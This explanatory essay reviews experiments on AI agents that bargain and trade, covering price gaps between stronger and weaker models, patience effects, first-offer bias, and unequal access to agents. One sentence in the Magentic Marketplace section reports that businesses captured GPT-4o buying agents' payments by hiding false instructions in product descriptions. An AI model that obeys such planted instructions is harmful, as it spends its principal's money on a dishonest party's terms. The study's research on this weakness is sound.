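An advantage per game that is one tenth as large takes about 100 times as many games to make the stronger agent equally likely to win overall. So if a contest is long enough and rewards only the overall winner, the small gap that remains after learning levels off can still make the stronger agent almost certain to take the whole reward.

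Clients can create such a contest without intending to. If 1,000 law firms each test A and B on a single contract and hire the winner, A gets about 640 clients. If they each test 101 contracts, A gets about 998, even though neither agent has improved. When clients compare agents carefully, an incumbent can no longer rely on their habits, but almost all clients hire whichever agent is slightly better, unless the other charges less.

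The start-up investor Paul Graham (2023) attributes steep rewards for performance to exponential growth and to thresholds, such as the finishing line that lets a runner who is a few percent faster win every race. The two can reinforce each other, since the winning side in a battle usually suffers less damage, which makes it more likely to win the next one. His examples are mostly people and companies, which can serve only so many clients at once. The second-best human lawyer still gets work because the best one has limited time, but an AI agent can keep taking clients until its developer runs out of computing power.

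Bargaining usually lies between these extremes. Both sides gain from a deal, and skill affects how they divide the gain.

### A market for real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings in December 2025. Anthropic's model Claude first interviewed each person about what to trade and at what prices. Agents with $100 budgets then posted offers and haggled for a week without consulting the people they represented. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. One of the all-Opus versions was real, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000.

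For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences were 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid the same owner $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, which may matter more than the price differences, since people averaged fewer than six deals per run.

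People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, Haiku's deals averaged 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. If customers can't tell that their agent bargains badly, they have little reason to switch, and competition won't do much to reduce the disadvantage.

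The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues. Anthropic sells both models, so it has an interest in showing that the better one is worth having. Its price estimates use all 782 deals from the four versions. Anthropic acknowledges that these estimates may overstate Opus agents' bargaining skill if those agents also found better opportunities.

### Blunders and bargaining skill

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested nine models in simulated shopping. Each model bargained with every other, and with itself, over 50 real products at five budget levels, a design that implies about 20,000 negotiations. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost. To estimate what a weak agent costs its owner, they compared 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, using DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as the baseline:

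| Weak model facing DeepSeek-R1 | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | pays 2% more | receives 14% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pays 2% more | receives 8% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | pays 1% more | receives 7% less |

The sellers' losses are given as percentages of the price, and they are larger as percentages of profit. If the wholesale cost is 80% of the price, a 14% lower price removes 70% of the profit. But the average price was over $1.2 million because the products included real estate, so a few expensive properties probably dominate these figures.

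Weak agents also made plain mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B went over its owner's budget about 12% of the time, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the listed retail price.

If weak agents lose mainly because they blunder, a moderately good agent is safe, and a much better one gains little by facing it. But no fixed level of skill protects an agent if weak agents lose because their opponents bargain better.

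Newer models avoid most of the blunders. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the basic version, a seller can make a product for $30, and a buyer with private knowledge of demand can resell it for $60. For up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing a quantity and a payment. The oldest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, mid-range models in 0.6%, and flagship models in none.

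Ability was a less reliable guide to who got the larger share. GPT-5.2 got 37.9% of the gain when it bought from another GPT-5.2, and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2% when it bought from GPT-5.2. Across companies, this pattern did not hold. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, was about as good as its rivals at finding valuable deals but kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to them, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48%.

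Some of the advantage in bargaining comes from a model's habits rather than its ability. When Qwen models bargained with themselves, the buyer got 70% on average, compared with 40% when OpenAI's models did the same. Both sides were equally able, so the difference must come from how each model behaves as a buyer or a seller. A developer could probably change such habits with much less effort than it takes to build a more capable model.

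*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also found that strong models didn't simply take more. As a buyer, OpenAI's o3 averaged 44–50% of the gain, depending on the item's price range, and Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 42–48%. Their shares varied less with price than those of weaker models.

### Patience

In Liang and Xu's experiment, the largest influence on the split was a pair of numbers in the prompt, which told both agents how much of a deal's value each side would keep after a round of delay. Economists have long expected this to matter. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, which Liang and Xu use as a reference, the side that makes the first offer gets a share of

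(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁·δ₂)

where δ₁ is the fraction of the value that this side keeps after each round, and δ₂ is the fraction the other side keeps. If the buyer goes first and keeps 0.9 while the seller keeps 0.4, the buyer gets 94%. If they swap numbers, the buyer gets 16%.

Differences in patience accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the design could explain. That figure partly reflects the researchers' choice of very different levels of patience. Each side also knew the other's true level, whereas in a real negotiation a buyer could pretend to be patient and the seller might not believe it. Even so, the result suggests that wealth can substitute for skill, because a company that can wait a year for a settlement is in a stronger position than a claimant who needs the money for rent.

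By contrast, people's instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices in Anthropic's market after controlling for higher asking prices. An aggressive tone didn't change what either side would lose by waiting.

### When the fastest offer wins

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market in which customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors and businesses' agents make them offers. Every model they tested chose the first offer it received 60–100% of the time and seldom chose the third. They put the advantage of replying first at 10- to 30-fold. We can't tell from these rates how much better a later offer would have to be to win.

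If buying agents accept the first offer they receive, a selling agent that is slightly faster could get nearly all the business, like Graham's runner. This may even favour weaker agents, since smaller models usually reply sooner. The advantage may not last, because a developer could make its buying agent wait for several offers before choosing.

The same experiments make it hard to rank buying agents on one scale. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o but by 44% with the newer GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning. However, GPT-4o was much easier to cheat. Businesses could often capture its payments by hiding false instructions in their descriptions, while such tricks almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A weak buying agent can therefore lose money to a dishonest business even if that business has no clever agent of its own.

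### Whether the gains compound

A bargaining advantage compounds only if an agent uses its gains to gain more. Suppose a dealer using Haiku buys and resells goods at $20 and breaks even. By Anthropic's estimates, switching to Opus would let the dealer buy at about $17.55 and sell at about $22.68, a gain of 29%. If the dealer reinvested everything, $100 would become about $1,300 after ten rounds. But this assumes that the other traders never run out of money or get better agents.

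None of these bargaining experiments tests whether an agent's early gains help it win more later. Anthropic's market closed after a week. Zhu and colleagues, like Liang and Xu, studied separate negotiations, where winning one didn't help an agent win the next. Bansal and colleagues describe their markets as static and suggest repeated trading as an extension.

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) reports a longer simulation, in which 100 agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices for up to 26 simulated weeks in a model of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal. After two weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth had barely changed, with a correlation of 0.964. The rich stayed rich because almost nobody spent anything, not because wealth produced more wealth. When the researchers gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 agents, those agents still held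 96.7% of it 311 steps later. The choice of model affected every outcome measured, but this doesn't show how a strong agent would fare against a weak one in the same town.

Researchers could test directly for compounding by running two markets in which strong and weak agents start with equal money. In the first, agents could spend their gains on computing power, better models or more copies. The second would be identical, except that the researchers would take the gains away after each round. If the strong agents' lead in trading skill and earnings per round grew only in the first market, that would be good evidence of compounding.

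### Unequal access to agents

If better agents get better deals, people who can't afford them may fall behind. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, separate this concern into whether people can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. They argue that agents differ from earlier technologies because owners can delegate many tasks at once, and because one person's agent may compete directly with another's. For example, a tenant may get a worse deal when the landlord's agent improves, even if the tenant's own agent stays the same.

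Sharp and colleagues see some forces that could narrow the gap between people with strong agents and people with weak ones, and others that could widen it. Models are getting cheaper to run, and a basic agent may be good enough for most tasks. Several cheap agents can sometimes outperform an advanced one if they use different models or tools. But large groups of agents are expensive, and companies have a reason to reserve their best agents for customers who pay more. Banks, cloud providers and software platforms also control systems that agents need in order to act. People with few other resources may rely on their agents most, and so suffer most if those agents are weak.

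One proposal is "universal basic agency", which would entitle everyone to a useful agent, even if other people had better ones. This would help most with tasks such as claiming a benefit or finding an error in a bill, where an agent only has to reach a certain standard. It would help less in direct contests. If a public programme raised every agent's rating by 500 Elo points, an agent that used to win 64% of its games against another would still win 64%.

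*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions a remedy for such contests, in which agents carry credentials and deal only with others of similar ability. This might work when one neighbour sells another a bicycle, but few tenants could turn down a flat because the landlord's agent was more capable than theirs. The paper leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than existing inequalities, and predicts that agents will give people more power against online platforms. Rich people can already hire better lawyers, and agents could either widen that gap or give poorer people legal help they never had.

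### Intelligence and power

Patel argued that one company's pooled copies could learn every occupation, but he doesn't think the most intelligent agent will necessarily hold the most power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals makes heads of government the most intelligent people alive by definition. If it instead means skill with abstract ideas, we would expect physicists to run the world, and they don't. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

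The bargaining experiments can't refute this, because they leave out much of what Patel thinks matters. Anthropic gave every agent the same budget. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, so neither could threaten to take a better offer elsewhere.

A skilled agent can gain less from a weaker one when the weaker one's owner can trade elsewhere. Suppose an item is worth $60 to a buyer and $20 to its seller, which leaves $40 to divide. A selling agent that gets 60% of that instead of half earns its owner an extra $4. If the buyer can get the same item elsewhere for $30, the buyer won't pay more than that, so there is only $10 to divide and the same agent earns its owner an extra $1.

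A reader of Patel's essay objected that intelligence can matter a great deal even if other traits matter too, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. A harder objection to answer is that if power comes from cooperation, AI systems may gain much of it easily, because one AI can copy itself and share memories with its copies. Patel does expect automated firms to outcompete everyone else, but in ordinary commercial ways rather than because a single AI is smarter than everyone else.

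Copies of an agent can cooperate inside a firm, but the firm also needs clients who trust it, suppliers who will deal with it and a government that enforces its contracts. Established companies already have all three, and can buy or rent a strong agent. A newcomer with a slightly better agent would first have to secure all three.
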